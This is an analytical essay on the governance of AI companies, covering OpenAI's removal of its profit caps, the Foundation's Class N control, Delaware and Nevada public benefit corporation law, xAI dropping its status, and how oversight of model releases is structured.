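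The case for expecting better incentives comes from the theory of nonprofits. *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hansmann, 1980) defines nonprofits by a "nondistribution constraint", which lets them earn profits but bars them from paying those profits to the people who control them. Hansmann argued that the constraint is useful when customers or donors cannot check what they are getting. Someone who gives money for famine relief abroad can't see whether the food arrives, and would have good reason to distrust an organisation whose owners could keep whatever it didn't spend on food.

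Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) turned this into a model of commitment in *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs*. The head of a nonprofit can still take some of its profits as perks, such as a nicer office or shorter hours, but these are worth less to them than cash. Suppose cutting corners would earn 100, and the person in charge would dislike doing it as much as losing 40. The owner of an ordinary company would cut corners, but the head of a nonprofit who could only turn the 100 into perks worth 30 would not. Customers who understand this may pay more to deal with the nonprofit, so even a selfish entrepreneur can gain by giving up the right to the profits.

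The argument applies fairly well to AI developers, because the public can't easily check their safety work. But a nonprofit weakens the profit motive from the first dollar, whereas OpenAI's first investors kept all their profits until they had made a hundredfold return. Employees, who did the safety work, also had capped profit shares. The protection came mostly from directors who could not keep the nonprofit's money and had a duty to the mission. That protection would have been weak if the directors had come to treat making the nonprofit richer as the mission.

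In 2020 O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed a different limit in *The Windfall Clause*. AI developers would promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits, such as those above 1 percent of the world's economic output. The promise would cost them little in expectation because few companies were likely to make that much. The proposal was mainly about distributing profits, and its threshold did not depend on how much each investor had put in.

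Taking only part of the excess leaves investors with more incentive to take risks. Suppose the investor in the first table kept half of everything above 1 billion. A win would then pay 2 billion instead of 1 billion, making the gamble worth 1 billion on average, again more than the safe 0.9 billion. A designer needs to take nearly all of the excess to discourage gambling, but can take less if the goal is to share a windfall without deterring investors.

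### Why OpenAI gave up the caps

OpenAI said that it could not raise enough money with the caps in place. In December 2024 it wrote that it needed more capital because other companies were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, and that investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" at that scale. OpenAI added in a court filing that its major competitors could all offer investors and recruits ordinary shares (quoted by Not For Private Gain, 2025, a coalition of former OpenAI employees, academics and nonprofit groups).

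Engadget and Mint both report that, under the terms of OpenAI's October 2024 funding round, the 6.6 billion dollars it raised would turn into debt if it did not restructure within two years. This is strong evidence that investors disliked the old structure, but it doesn't show how much of their objection was to the cap itself. In its filing, OpenAI complained that capped profit shares were unfamiliar, which is different from saying they were worth too little.

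Capped returns could easily be too small to justify a risky investment. Suppose $10 million buys a 1 percent chance of $3 billion and otherwise returns nothing. Without a cap, the investment is worth $30 million on average. If the payout is capped at $1 billion, it is worth $10 million, so the investor only breaks even on average. Investors in risky startups rely on a few huge successes to pay for many failures, and a cap limits how much they can earn from those successes.

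Altman gave another reason for removing the caps in a letter to employees that OpenAI (2025) published in May. He wrote that the caps made sense when it seemed that one AGI effort might dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Competition should indeed keep any one company's profits down, but if that made OpenAI unlikely to reach its caps, keeping them would have cost investors little. The investors who demanded that the caps be removed presumably thought very large profits were still possible, unless they just found the arrangement too hard to value.

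Some critics of OpenAI found this part of the change tolerable. *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control* points out that the old structure made the company less attractive to investors, so OpenAI had to give away more of the company to people who wanted to maximise profit. It says a normal distribution of profits could be a fair compromise if OpenAI carried it out fairly.

### What the nonprofit got in exchange

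In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped interests with ordinary stock, in the same restructuring that changed how the nonprofit controls the business. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that all holders now own the same type of stock and share proportionally in any growth. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26 percent stake worth about 130 billion dollars. It also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

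The Foundation therefore exchanged a claim on all profits above the caps for a claim on roughly a quarter of all profits. Which is worth more depends on how successful OpenAI becomes and on the total of the caps. That total would have been $1 trillion, for example, if OpenAI had raised the $10 billion that it expected in 2019 to need and capped returns on all of it at 100 times the investment.

| Total value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's old claim above the caps | 26 percent stake, without the warrant |
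|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | 0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The 26 percent stake is better for the nonprofit below about $1.35 trillion and worse above it. This comparison leaves out the ordinary stake of about 2 percent that the nonprofit reportedly held before, and any new shares that would dilute the 26 percent. The nonprofit may have gained from the exchange if Altman is right that no company will dominate, but if he is wrong, the public has lost most of its claim in the situation the cap was meant for. In 2019 Altman said that an AGI company's possible gains were "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

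Nobody outside OpenAI can fill in the table properly, because the company has not disclosed the caps. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) says the coalition would be pleased if the nonprofit's stake and warrant together matched the expected value of what it gave up, judged by the financial projections OpenAI shows investors. The coalition considers this unlikely, and counts the deal as a loss for the public if they fall short. The economists Oliver Hart, Luigi Zingales and Joseph Stiglitz had signed the coalition's earlier letter, which warned of a possible "massive reallocation of wealth" from humanity to shareholders.

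The Foundation got a better deal than the one first discussed. According to the coalition, reports in January 2025 had put the Foundation's future stake at around 30 billion dollars, or between 9 and 19 percent of the company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, negotiated with OpenAI over the restructuring. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), his office says he won concessions ensuring that charitable assets are used for their intended purpose.

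The nonprofit also got its wealth much earlier. Taylor (2025), who chairs its board, stressed in *Built to benefit everyone* that it now had a path to major resources before AGI arrives. Under the old arrangement, it might have waited decades for above-cap profits that never came. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting The New York Times on a tax filing, reports that the nonprofit had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025. By the end of the year, it held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares. If those rights are the warrant, as they appear to be, outsiders now have a first estimate of its value, though not its terms. If AI needs public-interest spending soon, money now may be worth more than a larger claim on distant profits.

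Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant will make the Foundation favour speed over caution when it reviews a release, because the share price has to rise tenfold within 15 years. But OpenAI says the payout depends on the price at the end of the 15 years, so reaching the target early earns nothing extra. A three-month delay would affect the payout only if it still affected the share price in 2040.

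The warrant is more likely to encourage gambling. Suppose the Foundation could choose between a certain ninefold rise in the share price and a gamble with even chances of a seventeenfold rise or shares worth nothing. If it held only its 26 percent stake, it would do better with the certain rise, because the gamble's average return is 8.5-fold. But the warrant pays only if the gamble succeeds. The gamble would therefore be worth more to the Foundation on average if the warrant were then worth over 130 billion dollars, or about 1.5 percent of the company's value after a seventeenfold rise.

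The nonprofit's old claim to every dollar of profit above the caps rewarded gambles even more strongly. But the incentives of investors and employees changed more. Before October 2025, those near their caps had a financial reason to resist such gambles. Now their gains are uncapped, so they benefit from any further rise in the share price.

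## What does public benefit corporation status require of directors?

When OpenAI replaced its capped interests with ordinary stock, it issued the stock through a public benefit corporation, the legal form Anthropic already had. Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the law lets directors protect outsiders at shareholders' expense but puts little pressure on them to do so.

### Three interests and no weights

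Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit. Almost anything qualifies, including artistic, religious and scientific benefits, as long as it helps someone other than the stockholders in their role as stockholders. The directors must then run the company in a way that balances three things:

- the stockholders' financial interests
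- the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects
- the public benefit named in the charter

Directors must therefore consider the people an AI accident would hurt, even if the company's stated benefit has nothing to do with safety. But the law doesn't set how much weight each interest gets, so in the formula V + λH, directors have to consider H but can choose λ.

Courts will rarely second-guess that choice. A director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". In the example, delaying the release costs the company 5 and saves outsiders 500. A board with a λ of 0.02 would delay, and one with a λ of 0.005 would not. Both decisions would probably survive a lawsuit. A shareholder could argue that nobody of sound judgment would expose strangers to an expected loss of 500 to save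 5, but that argument depends on the 5 percent risk of an accident. If the managers had credibly told the board that the risk was 0.1 percent, the board would have expected a delay to cost the company 9.9 and save outsiders only 10.

The requirement that directors be informed probably affects a developer more than the requirement that they balance interests. A board that approved a release without asking about the danger to outsiders would be in a much weaker position than one that read a risk assessment and went ahead.

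Directors are also unlikely to owe damages for getting the balance wrong. Delaware lets a company's charter exempt directors from damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under the PBC rules, a failure to balance properly counts as neither disloyalty nor bad faith if the director has no conflict of interest, unless the charter provides otherwise. Owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict, so a director with $100 million of shares can vote against a costly delay and still count as disinterested.

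At least every two years, a PBC must send its stockholders a statement on how well it has served the public benefit and the people it affects. The statement must give the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the results. The board therefore both chooses the standards and assesses the company against them. A charter can require the company to publish the statement or get outside certification, but by default the company has to do neither.

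### Who can take the directors to court

People who would be hurt by an accident cannot enforce the balancing duty. Their interest in the public benefit or in the company's conduct does not create a duty that directors owe them. If injured, they could sue under ordinary accident law, as they could with any company, but they couldn't ask a court to stop a release on the grounds that the board had given their safety too little weight.

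Only stockholders can sue to enforce the directors' balancing duty, and the plaintiffs must generally own, individually or together, at least 2 percent of the outstanding shares. For companies on a national stock exchange, the threshold is "the lesser of" 2 percent and shares with a market value of at least 2 million dollars. The 2 million dollar figure is lower for any listed company worth more than 100 million dollars. At a listed company worth 1.5 trillion dollars, it amounts to about one share in 750,000, and eighty people with 25,000 dollars of shares each could meet it together. Without that alternative, plaintiffs would need 30 billion dollars of stock, which would exclude nearly everyone except the founders, the largest funds and a few corporate backers.

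| Company | Smallest holding that can sue |
|---|---|
| Listed, worth $50 million | $1 million (2%) |
| Listed, worth $1.5 trillion | $2 million (about 0.00013%) |
| Unlisted, worth $850 billion | $17 billion (2%) |

The last row roughly matches OpenAI's position in May 2026, when Malay Mail's *Musk grilled on AI profits at OpenAI trial* (2026) put its value at more than 850 billion dollars. The 2 million dollar alternative applies only to listed companies, so if OpenAI listed at the same value, the holding needed to sue would fall from 17 billion dollars to 2 million dollars.

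A campaign group could buy $2 million of Anthropic's stock, but to sue over a reckless release, it would normally need to have bought the stock before the company decided on that release. This is because shareholders who sue on a company's behalf must normally have owned stock at the time of the decision they object to. If the group won, the likely remedy would be a court order to the company, because the directors would seldom owe damages.

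Investors who think the board is too cautious can also sue, since stockholders' financial interests are one of the three things the board must balance. These investors are more likely to have large holdings and a financial reason to pay for the lawsuit. They would also find it hard to prove that no sensible person would have approved the decision.

### What an ordinary board could not do

The business judgment rule also lets an ordinary Delaware board delay a release for the company's sake, and courts accept very general claims about long-term value. Dammann (2024) notes in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* that even scholars who think Delaware law puts shareholders first agree that it gives boards broad latitude to protect other people. To be legally safe, a board only needs to declare that protecting them is in shareholders' long-term interest.

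Directors can run into legal trouble when they admit to putting another aim ahead of stockholder value. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), eBay was a minority shareholder in craigslist, a website whose two controlling shareholders had kept most of its classified advertisements free. They adopted a poison pill that restricted eBay's ability to sell its shares in a block, and defended it as a way to preserve the site's public-service culture. Delaware's Court of Chancery struck the pill down. It objected to the use of a takeover defence against a shareholder for an aim that the directors could not connect to stockholder value, but it did not order craigslist to start charging for its free advertisements. Dammann reads the decision as requiring directors to try to increase the company's value for its stockholders.

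A PBC's directors don't need to justify the delay as good for the company. They could record in the minutes that it would cost shareholders 5 and spare outsiders 500, and that they chose it for that reason. An ordinary board that believed the same figures would have to find some benefit to the company or keep quiet about its motives. PBC status therefore helps a board that wants to be candid with its staff and investors.

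The difference between a PBC's board and an ordinary board should be largest when the company is for sale. Since the *Revlon* case of 1986, Delaware courts have required an ordinary board that is selling control for cash to seek the best price reasonably available. Suppose one bidder offers 1,000 and plans to release the model at once, and another offers 995 and promises to delay the release. An ordinary board would have to favour the higher bid. On the natural reading of the balancing duty, a PBC's board could recommend the lower one, though shareholders would still have to approve the sale. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Solomon, 2021) reports that lawyers were worried about the lack of precedent for PBC directors, and that one firm singled out takeovers and conflicts of interest.

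None of this keeps a board cautious once shareholders want something else. If they replace a board whose λ is 0.02 with one whose λ is 0.001, the new directors can consider the same three interests, read the same risk assessments and still release the next model early. Both boards would have complied with the law, and the company would still be a PBC with the same stated benefit.

Fisch and Solomon, two law professors, doubted the value of the PBC form for this reason. Dammann adds that a PBC that gives up substantial profits is an obvious takeover target. This risk resembles Hart and Zingales's amoral drift, except that the buyer also has to convert the company back into an ordinary corporation.

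### Dropping the status

A Delaware PBC drops the status by amending its charter. The board passes a resolution, and then the owners of a majority of the outstanding voting shares approve it. Until 2020, the law required two thirds, both to adopt the status and to abandon it. The legislature cut both thresholds to a simple majority, mainly to help existing companies convert. It also removed the original 2013 act's appraisal rights, which had let shareholders who objected to a conversion demand that the company buy them out at a value set by a court.

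Shareholders A, B and C hold 40, 35 and 25 percent of the company. Under the earlier two-thirds rule, either A or B could have kept the public benefit status without help, because the other two together hold less than 66.7 percent. Under the present rule, any two of the three can end it. C, who favours the delay, needs an ally to keep the status under either rule.

The board resolution is a weak obstacle where shareholders elect the whole board and can remove it, but a strong one where someone else appoints most of the directors, as at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California to take on duties that the statute does not impose.

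Companies can put the two-thirds requirement, or a higher one, back into their own charters. Dammann read the charters of all nineteen PBCs that had traded publicly by the end of 2023, excluding one shell company that had not yet bought a business. Only four required a supermajority to end PBC status. Thirteen of the other fifteen used supermajorities to protect other parts of their charters. He suspects that law firms were still learning, and he found more protective provisions at companies whose lawyers had taken a PBC public before. But the lawyers for those thirteen companies knew how to write a supermajority clause, so some of the companies may have wanted to keep PBC status easy to end.

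### xAI's fourteen months as a benefit corporation

Elon Musk's xAI chose Nevada, where the law on benefit corporations is stricter on paper. These are the main differences, with the Nevada column taken from Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations*:

| | Delaware | Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| What directors must do | Balance three interests | Consider seven listed factors, giving none priority unless the company has said it will |
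| Report | At least every two years; outside standard optional | Every year, using a standard that an independent body developed |
| Vote to end the status | Majority of outstanding voting shares | Two thirds of every class of shares, including classes that normally have no vote |

Nevada also requires the two-thirds vote for a merger that would end the status and for a sale, outside the normal course of business, of nearly all the company's property. Like Delaware, it gives the intended beneficiaries no claim against directors.

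SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a record from Nevada's online business registry, dates xAI's formation to 9 March 2023. The Decoder quoted the company's declared purpose as to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". That is nearly word for word the general public benefit that Nevada law requires of every benefit corporation, so it is little evidence of what xAI meant to do. The statute makes the board responsible for preparing the yearly report on the company's compliance, and only the standard used in the report has to come from outside. The Decoder incorrectly reported that an outsider would have to assess compliance.

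xAI gave up the status in May 2024, about fourteen months after its formation. It made no public announcement that the press picked up at the time. In May 2025, Fortune (2025) still named xAI alongside Anthropic as an AI company that had chosen to be a public benefit corporation. The change became widely known later that year, when CNBC reported on it from records filed with Nevada's secretary of state, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*.

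Under Nevada's rules, holders of at least two thirds of every class of xAI's shares must have voted to drop its public benefit status. The higher threshold did not protect the status because the people who held the votes no longer wanted it, or at least did not mind losing it. The public had no vote and apparently did not notice the change for a year. It is hard to say whether the change affected any decision about xAI's models, since Musk controlled the company before and after.

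xAI dropped its public benefit corporation status while Musk was suing OpenAI over its own move towards profit. At the trial in 2026, OpenAI's lawyer pressed him about all his companies being for-profit. "There's nothing wrong with having a for-profit organization," he answered, according to Malay Mail. His complaint was that OpenAI had started as a charity.

### What other benefit corporations have done

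Investors put money into PBCs, but usually less than into ordinary start-ups. Dorff and colleagues traced 707 funding rounds at 295 Delaware PBCs between 2013 and 2019, worth over $2.5 billion in total. Of the ten investors involved in the largest amounts of funding, nine were conventional profit-seekers, such as Google Ventures. To compare round sizes, they looked at the other deals of every investment firm that had backed at least one PBC.

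| Stage | Median round, PBCs | Median round, ordinary start-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | $1.6 million | $1.82 million |
| Early venture capital | $4.52 million | $7.05 million |
| Later venture capital | $5 million | $21 million |

PBCs still raised smaller rounds after Dorff and colleagues controlled for stage, age, industry and year. Investors may have been limiting their exposure to an unfamiliar legal form, or the kinds of business that become PBCs may need less capital. The later-stage median for PBCs comes from only 75 deals, and the largest round in the sample was $300 million, far below what a frontier developer raises. Anthropic has raised tens of billions of dollars as a PBC, so the status does not prevent a company from raising very large sums. However, Fortune reported that Sam Altman said in May 2025 that fundraising would "maybe be easier" if OpenAI were a "fully normal company".

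Dorff and colleagues also looked for signs of purpose washing, meaning the use of a social mission mainly as marketing. Consumer-facing PBCs raised an average of 13.7 million dollars each, and the others averaged 6.6 million. This difference would be consistent with investors valuing the label for its appeal to shoppers, but much of it may come from the insurer Lemonade, which raised 480 million dollars. If Lemonade counts as consumer-facing, leaving it out lowers the consumer-facing average to 8.7 million. The researchers could not determine whether any of the companies behaved differently because of their status.

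Benefit corporations' own reports are a poor source of information. Dorff and colleagues cite the law professor J. Haskell Murray, who found in 2015 that benefit corporation statutes give companies great freedom over what to report, with little or no check on quality. They add that state officials had shown little inclination to enforce the reporting rules.

Dammann's later study compared listed PBCs with ordinary companies of similar size that had been public for as long. The PBCs paid lower dividends relative to their assets and had less debt, which could mean they were keeping money for their social aims. But he had financial data for only seventeen of them, and young companies have many other reasons to hold on to cash. The PBCs' boards and their ratings on environmental and social issues were much like those of the ordinary companies. None of the PBCs made it easier for shareholders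 to sue over the public benefit. Nine of the nineteen PBCs had shares with different voting rights.

Veeva Systems, which sells software to drug companies, had been publicly traded for seven years when its shareholders voted overwhelmingly in early 2021 to make it a PBC. Its stated benefit includes making the industries it serves more productive and creating good jobs. A software company would want productive customers anyway, so the board seldom has to choose between this benefit and the share price. The vote is good evidence that ordinary investors will accept PBC status, but it only weakly supports the claim that they would accept a delay that cost them money.

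Etsy, the online marketplace for handmade goods, shows what can happen when investors do object. It went public with a certification from B Lab, a nonprofit that rates companies' social performance and requires the companies it certifies to eventually become benefit corporations or change their charters similarly. After activist shareholders pressured it, Etsy realigned its mission and let the certification go without ever becoming a PBC.

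## How does a nonprofit foundation control OpenAI?

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the whole board of OpenAI Group PBC, so the company's shareholders elect no directors. At Etsy, by contrast, activist investors could put pressure on directors because shareholders elected them. The Foundation itself has no shareholders, and its sitting directors choose new directors.

### How the nonprofit almost gave up control

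OpenAI's *Certificate of Incorporation* (2015) created a Delaware non-stock corporation, so investors cannot buy shares in the nonprofit. From 2019, the nonprofit directly managed OpenAI's for-profit arm, and its board could decide any question about the business.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it was reconsidering this arrangement. Under its plan, a new public benefit corporation would run and control the business, while the nonprofit would hire its own staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have owned shares, but the coalition Not For Private Gain points out that it would have had no more power than any other minority shareholder.

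OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object to its recapitalization. State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf because charities have no owners to do so. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had authority because the nonprofit operates and holds assets in the state.

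Critics lobbied both attorneys general. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that OpenAI's charitable purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it, and that the directors would breach their duty by giving up control over how OpenAI develops it. A separate group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta in April 2025 to protect OpenAI's charitable assets.

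On 5 May 2025 OpenAI reversed its plan and said that the nonprofit would keep control of the new company. Ten days later, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI still disputed the critics' case, accusing the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

Jennings's office attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. The office has an interest in claiming credit, but the claim is plausible because either attorney general could have taken OpenAI to court. OpenAI may also have wanted to protect itself from a takeover. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile bid from Elon Musk.

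OpenAI completed the restructuring, which it calls a recapitalization, on 28 October 2025. OpenAI says the Foundation then held 26 percent of the company, Microsoft roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. Fortune (2025) put Microsoft's stake at around $135 billion.

### The share that appoints the board

The Foundation's power to choose OpenAI's board comes from Class N, a separate class of stock that only it holds. Its 26 percent stake would not normally be enough. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed the day before the restructuring closed, the Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors for as long as the Foundation holds Class N stock. As Bracy noted, the Foundation could therefore sell its entire 26 percent stake and still appoint every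 director.

The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change its corporate governance guidelines
- change the part of its charter that states its mission
- sell itself or a material part of its assets
- issue more Class N stock
- create other stock that can vote on electing directors, with some exceptions for its Class B stock
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder

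These approvals protect the structure but don't cover ordinary business decisions, such as raising money, setting prices, choosing a chief executive or training a larger model. The Foundation can influence those decisions only through the directors it appoints, except where a decision concerns safety.

Class N stock protects the Foundation's control from share trading, which can defeat a supermajority rule. Investors who want faster releases can buy every ordinary share on offer without gaining a vote on appointments. But the Foundation's board can choose to give up the stock, so the protection depends on what its directors want.

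### Can other shareholders remove directors?

The memorandum calls the Foundation's power to appoint directors "sole", but doesn't use that word for its power to remove them. Not For Private Gain, citing the company's charter, reports that a two-thirds vote of the shareholders can also remove directors. Shareholders other than the Foundation cannot use this power to remove more than one third of the board in any twelve months.

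If every share votes and the Foundation opposes the removal, the support needed among the other shares depends on how much stock the Foundation still owns:

| Foundation's stake | Support needed among all other shares |
|---|---|
| More than 33.3% | Impossible |
| 26% | 90% |
| 15% | 78% |
| 0% | 67% |

The Foundation holds 26 percent of the company, so it could block the removal of directors it appointed if shareholders with about another 7.4 percent sided with it. Microsoft could supply those votes by itself. If the Foundation sold shares, it would keep its power to appoint directors, but investors could remove those directors more easily. Issuing new shares has the same effect because it dilutes the Foundation's stake.

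Even if investors won such a vote, the Foundation would choose the replacements. The company's board appears to have nine members, so investors could remove three in a year. Not For Private Gain still objects to the rule because investors could use it against directors who seem too devoted to the mission. A director might hesitate to vote for a costly delay if she expected to lose her seat over it. The risk seems small at present because nearly all the other shareholders would have to agree to remove her.

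### What the attorneys general required

Jennings and Bonta obtained nearly identical terms. Under the most important one, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety or security.

An ordinary PBC's directors balance V against H and choose λ. On safety questions, this rule removes V from the balance. In the example of the delayed release, waiting saves outsiders 500 and costs shareholders 5, and the board would have to disregard the 5. Taken literally, the rule would also require the board to disregard a cost of 50,000.

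Directors could still bring money into the decision by presenting it as a concern about the mission. OpenAI has always maintained that it needs enormous amounts of capital to pursue its mission, so a director could argue that a long delay would leave the company too weak to influence how AGI turns out. A court would struggle to distinguish that belief from ordinary concern for the share price. The rule is probably most effective at keeping small losses like the 5 out of the decision, because they could not plausibly endanger the mission.

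The rule's effect also depends on who decides what counts as a safety issue. OpenAI has not published a definition, and Bracy notes that the company's charter doesn't contain one. If managers treated a release date as a commercial matter, the directors could go back to weighing profit against the mission. Not For Private Gain faults the rule for not explicitly covering other subjects on which the two may conflict, such as lobbying.

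The company cannot repeal the rule by itself. Not For Private Gain says that the rule is in the article of the company's charter that contains the mission, and that the Foundation must approve any change to that article.

The agreements contain several lesser terms:

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | The company will follow the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement that includes a promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI | The promise is not in the company's legal charter |
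| Independence | Most of the company's directors will be neither employees nor managers, and will have no compromising ties | The company's board judges which ties are compromising |
| Resources | The company will give the Foundation staff, models and research access free of charge, and the Foundation's board will settle disagreements | The detailed contract is not public |
| Public reports | The company will report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year | It had published none by September 2026 |
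| Meetings | Foundation directors will be available to Bonta's office twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter | Nothing about the meetings is public |

The company's mission must also be identical to the Foundation's. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign group's assessment of OpenAI's first year under the agreement, criticizes OpenAI for dropping explicit references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring. The memorandum doesn't prevent this, because it preserves the wording in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. That wording, as quoted in the open letter, commits OpenAI to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" and doesn't mention safety separately.

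### Notice and enforcement

The Foundation must give Bonta's office at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction of the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. His office may hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant governance changes.

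If the Foundation's directors decided to surrender the Class N stock, Bonta would receive notice but could not veto the decision. He would have three weeks to persuade them against it or to ask a court to intervene. The Superior Court in San Francisco hears disputes about the memorandum, which remains in force until both sides agree in writing to end it.

The attorneys general can also act against the Foundation's directors for breaching their duty to the mission. Not For Private Gain suggests such breaches could include appointing company directors who undermine the mission, or letting a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons. This goes well beyond the law for an ordinary PBC, where only shareholders can enforce the balancing duty. However, the public still depends on two elected officials being willing to sue one of the most valuable companies in the country.

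Bonta's office has at least continued to investigate OpenAI. Bracy wrote in July 2026 that the office had confirmed an ongoing investigation in response to her coalition's records request. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, the office announced in September that it was investigating a break-in that summer by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who had donated $38 million to the nonprofit in its early years, sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, in 2024 over the company's shift towards profit. He claimed that they had broken a promise to keep OpenAI a charity and had enriched themselves. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he asked the court to return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, and unwind the restructuring.

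Elon Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI on 18 May 2026. After about 90 minutes of deliberation, an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* explains that he had three years to file a claim. The jury concluded that by 2021 he knew about the conduct he was suing over.

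Musk said he would appeal and complained, correctly, that the court had never ruled on the merits. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit arm, which had made the nonprofit a great deal of money. But the verdict mainly removed the immediate threat that a court would undo the restructuring. It did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a charitable promise or whether the new structure serves the mission.

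### Who decides whether to release a model?

OpenAI's managers make the first decision under the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold for dangerous capabilities and whether the safeguards are good enough. The group makes a recommendation, and Altman or someone he designates then decides, Stokel-Walker reports.

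The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the whole enterprise develops and deploys models. It can intervene at any point to ask for information, require extra safeguards or halt a release, even where the risk thresholds would allow the release.

Suppose the Safety Advisory Group in the delay example puts the risk of an accident at 1 percent and considers this acceptable. At that probability, the delay costs the company 9 and saves outsiders 100, so managers with a λ below 0.09 would release the model. The committee could accept the group's estimate and still require the delay, because its members may consider only the mission. If the committee thought the risk was 5 percent, it could act on its own estimate.

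The memorandum also promises the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Outsiders can't tell exactly what this means. Every major release might need the committee's approval, or the committee might only have a chance to object. Its powers depend on a September 2024 board resolution and a contract between the Foundation and the company, and OpenAI has published neither.

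OpenAI's public policy, the Preparedness Framework, predates the restructuring. Not For Private Gain (2026) found that OpenAI had not updated it since April 2025, although the policy calls for a review at least once a year. The framework therefore doesn't mention the division between the Foundation and the company or the committee's agreed power to require safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it would revise the framework.

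In May 2026 OpenAI also published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, and with European rules. It mostly covers models that OpenAI releases to outsiders, whereas the Preparedness Framework also covers models OpenAI uses internally. OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 if it fails to follow the new framework, but those penalties mostly don't apply to internal models, so the committee's authority may be especially valuable for those models.

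There is good evidence that the committee does more than approve whatever it receives. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified under oath at the Musk trial that it had twice formally requested a delay to a release. He said its requests for more data had held up a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. But he didn't say how much the delays hurt OpenAI. A company would accept a week's wait for missing test results much more easily than a delay that let a competitor release first.

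### Nine people on both boards

The Foundation has eleven directors, and nine of them, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. The other two are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom the Foundation appointed in September 2026. Both can attend the company's board meetings as non-voting observers.

If the Foundation decides by simple majority, Kolter and Christiano would need votes from four of the other nine directors to remove a company director. Those four would be overruling a company board on which they also sit. Altman also helps appoint the directors who oversee him, unless he recuses himself from the vote.

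Not For Private Gain argues that if most of the shared directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's control is effectively meaningless. That control would then mainly protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. Class N stock would resemble a founder's ten-vote shares, because it would keep the people already in control in place.

OpenAI replies that the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and helps the mission and the business advance together. This is reasonable as a point about information, because a Foundation board that met separately and heard about the company only from its managers might miss problems that a company director would notice. But under the memorandum, Kolter receives everything that the company's directors receive, including any additional safety information. This gives him much of the same knowledge without the conflicting duty,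 which suggests that OpenAI could keep the Foundation's board informed with fewer shared directors.

The agreements also require directors who serve on both boards to attend yearly training on their separate duties. This may help a director who is confused about which board she is acting for, but it won't help much if a director believes that whatever is good for the company is good for the mission.

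Several of the directors who would have to slow OpenAI down have business interests that give them reasons to want it to grow quickly. The *OpenAI Report Card* lists a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares. It also says that Altman's stakes in about nine companies that deal with OpenAI are worth over $2 billion. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, runs Sierra, a partner of OpenAI. Not For Private Gain adds that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. These ties do not mean that any director acted improperly.

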